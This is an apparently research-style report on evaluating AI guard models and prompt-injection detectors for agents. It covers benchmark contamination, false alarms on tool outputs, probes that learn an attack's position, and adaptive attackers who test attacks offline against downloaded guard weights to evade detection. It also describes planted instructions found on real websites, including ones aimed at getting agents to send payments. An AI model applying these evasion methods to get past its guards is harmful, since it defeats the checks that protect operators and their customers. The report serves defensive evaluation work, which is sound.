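A cleaner test would use newly written prompts in the style of the public ones. Detection should fall on these if the guard had memorised the public prompts, but not if it only struggles with unfamiliar styles. WildGuard's own evaluation comes close to this test. Rao and colleagues kept some of their generated prompts out of the training data, and WildGuard reached an F1 of 85.5% on the jailbreaks among them, so it could handle unseen prompts of a familiar kind. Distribution shift and disputed labels could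 therefore explain most of its drop on Young's prompts. There is no comparable evidence for Qwen3Guard.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop. A prompt-injection detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on a set it had not seen. The unseen set consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, with no attempt at manipulation, so a prompt-injection detector could work correctly and flag none of them. The zero therefore does not prove that the detector had memorised anything, although *GuardNet* treats the result as evidence of memorisation. The perfect score is still suspicious because of the overlap.

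Guards in live use also meet unfamiliar attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 examples and deployed at the end of March 2026. By June, Sangfor had found through monitoring that new kinds of misuse were getting past the guard, and it selected six to study. Three used an unfamiliar form of jailbreak, and the other three concerned subjects that the guard's training had not covered, such as help with gambling. These six cases don't show how often the guard missed attacks, but they show that gaps can appear within three months. Sangfor could retrain its guard for each new problem because it was monitoring the traffic.

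### From chat messages to records of an agent's actions

The shop's owner might want the same guard to check the record of the assistant's actions. Guards trained on chat do this poorly. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on ATBench, a set of long records of agents using tools. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 7.3%, and two versions of Qwen3Guard scored 9.8% and 8.3%. An F1 below 10% means that a guard missed more than 90% of the unsafe records, or that more than 90% of the records it flagged were safe.

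These guards do better on ordinary chats. The smaller Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored between 75% and 85% on four sets of ordinary prompts and between 66% and 86% on four sets of answers. An agent's record of tool calls looks different from a chat, and the harm may lie in a combination of steps that are each harmless. On agent records, the guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points, so a threshold chosen on chat messages would be of little use there.

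Pham and colleagues improved the smaller Qwen3Guard with a fairly small amount of extra training. They took 1,000 examples from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one three ways, as a conversation, as a record of one agent's work, and as a record of several agents working together. They then trained the guard to form similar internal representations of the different versions of each example. Its F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its scores on prompts and answers hardly changed. Without the training on similar representations, its F1 on ATBench reached only 42.6%.

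An F1 of 66% still leaves many errors, a serious limitation for a guard that approves refunds. The extra training examples were also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard will work with new tools or policies. AgentDoG, a specialised guard, did somewhat better at 71.1%. An operator who wants to check actions should therefore choose a guard built for that purpose and test it on the application's records.

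Chat guards may be more useful to an agent when the attack is in the user's instruction. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), 48% of malicious instructions led an agent to cause the intended physical harm in a simulator. Every guard tested lowered this rate substantially. The guards also interrupted some safe tasks, and the agent generally completed fewer of these tasks with guards that raised more false alarms.

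### Ordinary, novel and persistent misuse

The shop can expect a good guard to stop most ordinary misuse, such as a customer asking outright for something harmful or pasting in a well-known jailbreak. The three best guards in Young's study caught 83% to 91% of the public attacks. The main model will refuse some of the attacks the guard misses, but the results from Xu and colleagues show that the guard may miss the same kinds of prompts that get past the model.

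The shop should plan on the guard missing more than half of novel misuse attempts, because the same three guards caught between 30% and 44% of Young's new attacks. Those figures come from one small set of prompts and could be too low, since some of the labels are debatable, but they are a safer basis for planning than a developer's results on public test sets. The shop can get a better estimate by having staff write new attacks on its own rules about refunds and customer data, and keeping those prompts private so they do not end up in a future guard's training data.

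A persistent user is harder to stop, because one success may be enough. Suppose a guard catches 90% of attempts, and a user tries 20 different wordings. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one gets past the guard would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real figure could be lower, because similar wordings tend to get similar verdicts, or higher, because people learn from each refusal. Attackers who know which guard is in use can succeed even more often by adapting their prompts to it.

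Repeating the same message can also work against an unguarded model, because its replies vary. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, and half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to their language-model judge. If a prompt guard gives the same text the same score, it will block every repeat of a message it has blocked once. An answer guard judges a new reply on each attempt, so it has another chance to make a mistake.

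Repeated attempts make an attacker easier to identify. The customer who tries 20 wordings against a guard that catches 90% of them will raise about 18 flags. The shop could, for example, suspend an account after three flags in a day, as long as its false-alarm rate is low enough that honest customers rarely reach that number. This would not stop someone who keeps opening new accounts. It would also do little against a slow attack in which each message looks harmless and raises no flag, like the conversational attack that Llama Guard hardly affected in *HE-Guardrail*.

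## How well open detectors catch planted instructions

Operators often choose an injection detector by its score on a public test. Liu checked whether such scores predict how well a detector performs inside an agent, and found that they can be badly misleading. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in a test called BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with its threshold set for 1% false positives each time.

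### AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace with an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and some need up to 18 tool calls. Each task comes with a correct sequence of calls. The data also contains marked places, such as the body of an email, where a tester can insert an attack. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language model for this check because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the model judging it.

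*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up orders, arranges returns and changes addresses in a database. This is the closest of the three tests to the shop's assistant, but it contains no attacks because Yao and colleagues designed it to measure how reliably agents follow company rules.

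*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BIPIA benchmark. It gives a model one piece of outside text at a time, such as an email, a table or an answer to a programming question, with an attack inserted at the beginning, middle or end. BIPIA contains 250 attack instructions, half for training defences and half for testing them. It does not include tools or tasks with several steps.

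### Replaying tasks without a language model

To measure false alarms, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks directly, without a language model choosing the calls. This produced 339 outputs. The data contained no planted instructions, so every flag was a false alarm.

Liu then produced injected outputs in four steps:

1. Run the correct calls in the unaltered environment and save each output.
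2. Insert an attack at every marked place in the data.
3. Run the same calls again.
4. Compare the two versions of each output. If they differ, label the new one "injected", and otherwise "harmless".

Liu first tried labelling the outputs by searching them for the attack's text. But AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it writes out a tool's result, so the search missed every instance of one common attack. It labelled those outputs as harmless, so correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

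τ-bench has no marked places, so Liu had to choose one. In an online marketplace the seller writes the product's name, and Liu added attack instructions there, taking all 62 of them from another collection, InjecAgent. Replaying 675 retail and airline tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs, and the altered product names gave 584 injected ones. From BIPIA, Liu used emails, tables and programming answers, with attacks only from the half reserved for testing.

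Liu ran fifteen open detectors on this material, the oldest from 2023 and the newest from 2026, along with the Qwen and Llama judges that also receive the user's request. Liu excluded two other popular detectors because they flagged every passage in a sample of software documentation; one also flagged the sentence "The weather is nice today."

### Detection from one test to another

The table shows four of the detectors and both judges. The detection rates are for a 1% false-positive rate in each test. The last two columns show the share of harmless outputs flagged and the share of harmless tasks blocked at the default threshold of 0.5.

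| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | False alarms / tasks blocked, AgentDojo | False alarms / tasks blocked, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% / 59.8% | 11.0% / 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% / 2.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 1.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% / 17.5% | 46.2% / 67.7% |
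| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | Not reported | 4.4% / 9.0% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | Not reported | 5.4% / 9.6% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73% of AgentDojo's injected outputs, but also 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Some of those harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold high enough to pass them also passed nearly every attack, which is why PIGuard's result was only 2.1%.

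Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector made for text that reaches agents, did best on both agent tests. Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer attacks, but it performed consistently across the two tests and raised hardly any false alarms. Both would be better choices for the shop than PIGuard, even though PIGuard does far better than either on BIPIA. The judges did respectably without being trained for this job, but they caught fewer attacks than Horizon-Labs and cost more to run.

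Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often two tests put a pair of detectors in the same order. A value of 1 means that every pair comes in the same order on both tests, and 0 means that half of them do. The correlation between detection on BIPIA and on AgentDojo was 0.01, so one ranking was useless for predicting the other. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, which means that roughly 64% of pairs came in the same order. With only fifteen detectors, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size, but the sample is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

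The AgentDojo detection rates rest on few harmless outputs. Liu repeated the replay with three kinds of attack, and outputs that no attack touched were the same each time. The published counts therefore imply only 195 different harmless outputs, of which a detector may flag one or two before it exceeds the 1% limit. One unusual output can change a detector's score a great deal, which is why the Llama judge's 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%. PIGuard's interval runs from 0% to 4.4%, so it clearly fails.

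### False alarms on tool outputs

Detectors' rankings on false alarms were much more consistent between the two agent tests than their rankings on detection. The rank correlation for false alarms was 0.67, which means about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both tests. An operator could reasonably use someone else's false-alarm measurements on tool outputs to rule out the worst detectors.

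False-positive rates varied more between benchmarks than the detectors' ranks did. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs but 4.8% of τ-bench's, while Prismor flagged 6.5% and 46.2%. A deployer still has to measure its own rate, and to do so on tool outputs, because rates on ordinary prose can be much lower. The second version of a Protect AI detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

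Formatting is part of the problem. AgentDojo's tools return lists of named fields, such as a sender, a date and a message. When Liu removed the field names and gave PIGuard only the values, its false alarm rate in the detection test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught as many attacks as before. An operator can make this change in a few lines of code. At a strict threshold, however, the change raised detection only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

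Sheltron, the small detector that accepts labels for a text's origin, had a false alarm rate of 85.6% when τ-bench's outputs were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results. An operator who left the setting at "other" might blame the detector for a mistake in the surrounding software.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and blocked 59.8% of the tasks. The tasks average about 3.5 outputs each. If every task had exactly 3.5 and the errors were independent, PIGuard would block roughly 70% of the tasks (1 − 0.705³·⁵).

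Unequal task lengths can explain such a difference even if errors don't cluster. Suppose half the tasks had one output and the other half had six, which also gives an average of 3.5. With independent errors, PIGuard would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 87.7% of the long ones, or 58.6% overall. Each additional output in a long task adds less to the chance of a block, because PIGuard has probably already blocked the task at an earlier output.

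False alarms also block fewer tasks when several fall in the same task. PIGuard wrongly flagged about 100 outputs across 58 tasks, an average of 1.7 per blocked task.

Other detectors' results on the same tasks help to separate the two explanations, because the task lengths are identical. Protect AI's second version flagged 30.1% of the outputs and blocked 69.1% of the tasks. The first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the outputs but blocked only 53.6% of the tasks, so its false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. It is still unclear how much of PIGuard's ten-point difference comes from clustering. Some of it may be chance, because the 95% interval for PIGuard's blocked tasks runs from 51% to 70%.

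A replay follows the correct calls, but a live agent may take a different route or recover after losing an output. *SpanGuard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with live agents on AgentDojo. With no attacks present, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini completed 73.7% of its tasks without a detector, 75.8% with Prompt Guard and 40.0% with PIGuard.

When Wang and colleagues added six kinds of attack, 30.8% of attacks succeeded without a detector, 21.8% with Prompt Guard and 1.3% with PIGuard, but PIGuard also prevented the agent from finishing nearly half of the work it would otherwise have done. Most of Prompt Guard's failures came from two of the six kinds, which succeeded 54% and 57% of the time, far above the 21.8% average.

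Debenedetti and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2024, when they tried a Protect AI detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything. The detector reduced the attack success rate to 8% but had too many false positives to be practical.

### What PIGuard had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu searched it for material from the tests and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including full emails, tables and programming answers with and without attacks. The data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

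BIPIA's rules allow this, because the training half exists for training. Liu tested PIGuard on attacks from the other half and found none of them in PIGuard's training data. Including the training half would have raised its score only from 95.1% to 97.9%. But the attacks in both halves come from the same designers and follow the same insertion rules. PIGuard's score therefore shows how well it handles new examples of a familiar kind of attack, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar kind.

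A small amount of such material may be enough. Li and Liu, who developed PIGuard, described a training set of 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. The BIPIA inputs would make up about 1.5% of that set. Li and Liu also noticed that public datasets cover some formats used by attackers poorly, such as spreadsheet files, so they generated 435 extra examples to fill the gaps.

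PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions that Liu had planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts with no tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the nine it had never seen, which suggests that it had not learned to recognise the instructions themselves.

The small difference in favour of the new instructions is probably due to chance, since there were only nine of them. More importantly, familiarity gave no visible advantage. This fits Liu's view that detectors depend on a familiar form of text, so having seen an attack's wording helps little when the surrounding text is new.

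Horizon-Labs's lead in both agent tests also supports this. Liu searched the five public sources of agent-style injections in its training data and found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo attack template or InjecAgent instruction. Those sources contained many other instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

Prismor's results also fit this explanation. Its 2026 model card, *prompt-guard-1.5b*, describes training on about 10,000 labelled prompts and lists attacks embedded in ordinary reviews and emails as a known weakness. Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, which are addressed openly to the model, much like a user's attack in a chat window. It caught 15.2% of the instructions planted in τ-bench's product names, which look different from such attacks.

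This evidence is incomplete because searches for exact copies miss paraphrases, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough to search. Horizon-Labs' lead could come from the form of its training text, but the two detectors also differ in size and design. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same attacks, with the attacks in a different form for each copy. Pham and colleagues came close to this by rewriting ordinary safety examples as agent records, which improved a chat guard's results on agent records. Their test concerned unsafe behaviour in general, but it shows that changing the form of familiar material can help.

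### When a detector recognises the dataset

A developer who mixes several datasets, trains a detector on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest can overestimate how well it works, even without training on the published test. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text.

Fomin trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations. In the ordinary test, where the training and test data both included examples from every dataset, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

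One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising the source would often be enough to give the right label. For example, a classifier might learn that anything resembling an email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose staff emails researchers often use, is harmless. A shop that relied on this classifier could then miss attacks sent by email.

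Fomin does not claim that these cues cause the whole drop. Removing the 14 suspicious features the analysis had identified barely changed the results, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The results also varied between models in ways that nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while a classifier on a small Qwen model caught none.

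### Mozilla.ai's earlier verdict

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, rated PIGuard much more favourably. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared ten open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and was the only detector to do well on both. Sentinel, another detector, had an F1 of 87% on emails but only 3% on tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guard against indirect prompt injection and permissive enough to let harmless prompts through.

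Liu's audit undermines the first part of that conclusion. Mozilla.ai meant to test detectors on tasks unlike those in their training, but PIGuard's training data included BIPIA emails and tables. The other detectors may not have been trained on similar data.

Mozilla.ai took the harmless items from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training chat guards, so the attacks were in emails and tables while the harmless texts were messages to a chatbot. A detector could have scored well just by telling documents from chat messages, and the test could not measure how often it would wrongly block a harmless email or table.

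Even on those terms, PIGuard was less permissive than the conclusion suggests. Mozilla.ai reported precision and detection but no false-positive rate. Its published figures imply that PIGuard flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts in both the email test and the table test. PIGuard's F1 was still high because attacks made up half of the items in the email test and two thirds in the table test.

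### Attacks that change the answer

All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to trigger an action. BIPIA also includes instructions to start an unrelated task or change the answer to the user's question, so Liu broke down the BIPIA results by the attacker's goal.

Instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, with its BIPIA training, caught 93%. The next best, the first Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and no other detector or judge that Liu examined this way caught more than 20%. Such an attack might do little more than waste the shop's time, though an assistant that follows it will probably also leave its proper work undone.

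Results for other goals varied by detector. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that altered the answer to the user's question, but 16% of the code attacks that would change a user's system. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those code attacks and just 1% of the instructions that altered answers.

The judge may have done poorly largely because its instructions asked only about unrequested actions and tasks and told it to ignore ordinary requests between people. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four differently worded instructions for spotting attacks, without showing it the user's request. Depending on the wording, it caught from 11% of indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged nine in ten harmless BIPIA emails. An operator who uses a judge should test several wordings, each on both attacks and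 harmless text.

### Probes that learn the position of an attack

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's activations, have some of the highest published scores. Their AUROC is between 0.97 and 1.00 in the usual test on AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath found in October 2026 that a classifier could achieve most of this performance without reading the text or the activations.

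The classifier received seven numbers about the conversation. Four described the position, such as how many steps the agent had taken, and three measured the length of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 when trained on tasks from the same applications, and 0.91 to 0.96 on new applications. With position alone, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

It worked because researchers usually take the harmless examples from other points in the same attacked tasks, before the injection arrives or after it has passed. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable steps, and they make the tool output longer. A probe can learn these patterns instead of the difference between a price list and a price list with an attack in it. Testing on new tasks doesn't expose the mistake, because those tasks have the same patterns.

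Kale and Vishwanath exposed it with a "clean twin", which is the same point in the same task without the injection. They also tested harmless notices formatted like the attack and harmless instructions addressed to a human reader. Then they added clean twins, harmless notices, more ordinary traffic and some plain-text attacks to the training data and trained a new probe. The table gives the median share flagged across six open models at the default threshold, in applications from the probes' training data.

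| Text that the agent has just read | Usual probe | Probe with the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same output without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the new training examples. When Kale and Vishwanath trained a probe with the new method on the old data, it still flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the harmless notices.

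The gain was less complete in applications that were not in the probes' training data. False alarms stayed low, but the new probe flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the usual one. At a stricter threshold, which allowed flags on 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the usual probe caught 87% of the attacks that had worked on the agent and the new probe caught 74%. Most clean twins scored below this threshold, so the usual probe wrongly flagged fewer of them. The added examples are therefore most useful to an operator who runs a probe at a loose threshold and sends its flags to a slower check. At the default threshold, the examples reduced those checks from about 315,000 to 74,000 per million tool outputs.

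Liu's figures allow a rough clean-twin test of PIGuard, although Liu did not present them that way. Of the 339 clean outputs, 144 came from calls that would later return an attack. The published rates imply that PIGuard flagged about 42% of these 144 outputs when they were clean. After Liu inserted the attacks, it flagged 73%. PIGuard responded to the injections, but many of its apparent detections were probably outputs it would have flagged anyway.

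### Simulated tools and the shop's own

AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from invented databases. Real web pages, long contracts and forwarded emails are messier, and field names alone could triple PIGuard's false alarms, so the exact rates will not carry over to a real application. Kale and Vishwanath's results come only from AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker accounts in many tasks, so a probe may have learned to recognise a particular bank account or email address.

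The τ-bench detection rates depend on Liu's decision to plant every attack in a product name. Horizon-Labs caught all of them, but a product review or a message from a seller gives an attacker more room and might favour a different detector. Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless items that the test used, which makes every detector look better than it should. The broad findings are the most likely to hold elsewhere. Detectors made for agent inputs did better on those inputs, and some popular older ones flagged far too many harmless records.

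The shop can repeat Liu's procedure on its own assistant. It could take a few hundred finished tasks that staff have checked, replay their tool calls on a copy of the order database and mailbox, and count the tasks that the detector flags at least once. It could then add test instructions to supplier emails, product names and customer reviews in the copy, run the same calls again and compare the outputs. The replay needs no language model, so it takes little more compute than running the detector.

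Even with more realistic data, such a replay would still be limited because its attacks are fixed in advance, as all of Liu's were. Liu calls the measured detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knows which detector is in use can write the instruction to evade it.

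## Attackers who adapt, and what public guard weights change

A static test measures how many existing attacks a guard catches, but in a real deployment, attackers decide what to send after the operator has installed the guard.

Suppose a guard catches 97 of the 100 attacks in a public test. An attacker who knows which three got through can send only those, and the guard's detection rate falls to 0%. A static test measures the guard's average chance of flagging the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker looks for an attack the guard is unlikely to flag, and the lowest chance in the set is never above the average. The attacker can also write new attacks. A static score is therefore an upper bound on how well the guard does against someone who adapts to it.

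To succeed, an attacker's text must get past the guard and also influence the main model, which limits the texts an attacker can use. Meta gives this limit as a reason to use Prompt Guard even though attackers can adapt to it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test language-model defences as they test other security systems. It follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

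### Weights, scores and verdicts

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With a guard, an attacker may have its weights, see its scores, or learn only whether it blocked a request. The table shows who has each level of access when the guard is private and when it is an unmodified public download.

| Knowledge | Private guard | Unmodified public guard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Insiders, or someone who steals the file | Anyone who downloads the guard |
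| Scores | Outsiders only if the application reveals them | Anyone who runs the download |
| Blocked or not | Customers in the chat window; seldom the sender of an email | Anyone who runs the download, for any text |

An operator who uses an unmodified public guard therefore gives away all three levels to anybody who knows or guesses which guard it is. The shop may show customers only a polite refusal, but a customer can run the guard at home and get its score for the same message. The shop can still keep its threshold, any written policy and the assistant's instructions secret. If its main model is also an unmodified download, an attacker can test attacks on that model too.

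Attackers who plant instructions benefit most from public guard weights. The sender of the false price list would normally never learn that the software had dropped the email. With a downloaded copy of the guard, the sender can test whether it flags the email before sending it.

### Detectors against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues got past most of the detectors they tested (Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Model Armor is proprietary, so secrecy alone did not protect it. In Meta's own test, which used fixed attacks, only 7.5% had succeeded against agents protected by Prompt Guard 2.

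The 90% figure comes from an automated attacker that could see each detector's score and verdict, had plenty of computing power and could keep trying. It is not an estimate of how many ordinary attacks would get through. A capable, patient attacker could realistically work this way against an unmodified public guard. Against a closed guard, that depends on how much the service reveals.

PIGuard's better result may be partly due to how readily it flags text, including harmless text. Lowering the other detectors' thresholds would not have solved the problem. Nasr and colleagues judged that detectors could not catch many of the successful injections without significantly more false alarms. Combining several guards did not stop the attacks either.

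They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who had only limited information and feedback. Where the researchers compared the two approaches directly, the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. That result does not show how likely a typical person is to succeed. But a shop on the open internet also faces many people at once, and one leak of its customer records could ruin it.

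Another of their results gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares the tool calls, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

### The case for and against publishing guards

The main argument against publishing a guard is that attackers can test their attacks on it in private. Suppose 5% of an attacker's wordings would get past the shop's guard, and the shop suspends an account at the third flag. If the verdicts are independent, the attacker has about a 14% chance of getting one through before the suspension (1 − 0.95³). An attacker with a copy of the guard can try wordings on their own machine, where the shop can't log the failures, and send the shop only one that passes.

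Publishing a guard's weights can also give many deployments the same weakness. An attack that works on one unmodified copy will get past every other copy with the same threshold and settings. Protect AI reports more than 4.1 million downloads of its first injection detector, though this doesn't measure deployments, since one company may download a model thousands of times. It also says that large companies and start-ups used the detector, and that some other security companies built products on it. A customer who buys guards from two companies could therefore get the same model twice without knowing it.

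But publishing a guard also lets anyone test it without the developer's permission. TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* describes a test by Lasso Security, which sells security products, in which 36% of attacks got past Perplexity's open guard for AI browsers. Outsiders can also test some closed guards, as the Model Armor result shows, but the provider can change the guard between tests or withdraw access. Publication also made Liu's audit of PIGuard possible, but the audit depended on the training data, which many developers don't release with the weights.

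Mozilla.ai made the case for openness at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Its *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) argues that guards need as much scrutiny as the models they protect, because they determine what people get to see. Most guards used to be proprietary, and outsiders knew them only through unexplained refusals. Open guards, and guards that accept a written policy, make independent evaluation possible.

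Mozilla.ai's example concerns refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation scored a model's answers to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Mozilla.ai turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into guard policies in English and Farsi. When it tested guards with these policies, some approved claims they could not check. Some also gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

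These are ordinary errors rather than evasions, so the example does not show that open guards resist attack. It is also stronger evidence for local policies than for open weights. At the conference, 35 participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search, and the two judging models Mozilla.ai names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, are both closed. A closed model can apply a policy in Farsi, but an outsider cannot retrain it for Farsi or keep using a version the provider has withdrawn.

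Small-scale retraining is already common. *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*, an individual's Vietnamese version of Meta's detector, caught 98.8% of the attacks in its own test set. Meta says that the first Prompt Guard can run, and even be fine-tuned, without a graphics processor. A team without the means to collect thousands of attacks and train a detector can install one in an afternoon.

Without a public guard, such a shop would often have no guard, or would rent one that sends customers' messages to another company. Publishing therefore does more good than harm for small operators who mostly face casual attackers. The balance is less favourable for a bank, which attracts determined attackers, but a bank can afford to build its own guard whether or not a public one exists.

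### Who attacks real deployments

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Meta likewise says that less motivated attackers usually use common, easily detected techniques. How much detectors help therefore depends on the mix of attackers, and the evidence about that mix is patchy.

Most people who try a jailbreak in a chat window seem to be amateurs. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find something out. This is a broad definition of jailbreaking, and probably few of these people meant harm.

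Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, drew on 2.2 million logged conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, even in data from communities that set out to break models. However, they identified jailbreaks by whether the user's messages scored as toxic. A polite, carefully planned attempt to get another customer's address would count as a normal conversation, so the method could miss the attackers the shop should worry about most.

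The best evidence on planted instructions comes from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and added results from two other search services. It confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which used one of 54 templates. Many came from site owners trying to keep AI systems from copying their content. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions. When the researchers gave 13 models a sample of the pages to summarise, the planted instruction worked in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

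These attacks look like the kind a detector should catch, but Khodayari and colleagues found them by searching for 3,963 known phrases, which would have missed new kinds of attack. Attackers may therefore repeat themselves less than the results suggest. Google ran a similar scan, also starting with well-known phrases, and acknowledged that it might miss uncommon ones. It found mostly unsophisticated pranks, search-engine tricks and experiments. Neither scan covered private email, which somebody targeting the shop would probably use.

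The mix appears to be changing. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests organised tools, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July another security company, Zscaler, had found sites that tried to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

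Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes some that the security company Proofpoint saw advertised on closed forums, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) puts the lowest price at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, Forcepoint and Zscaler all profit from concern about such attacks. But if the tools work, an unskilled attacker could rent a skilled one's methods, and the distinction between opportunistic and adaptive attackers would matter less.

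Attackers differ in the damage they do, so even a reliable count of them would not be enough to judge how useful a guard is. Suppose the shop faces 990 casual attacks a year that would each cost it $20, and ten adaptive ones that would each cost $50,000. A guard that stops 90% of the casual attacks and 10% of the adaptive ones would stop 89% of all attacks but reduce the shop's losses by only 13%, from about $520,000 to $452,000.

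### What an operator can vary

The shop can make its guard less predictable by fine-tuning it privately, so that it no longer exactly matches the copy the attacker downloaded. Meta recommends fine-tuning for accuracy as well. An attack rehearsed on the original might still work on the fine-tuned guard, since the two have much in common. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, another public adaptation of Meta's detector, remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks, as the original does, according to its developer.

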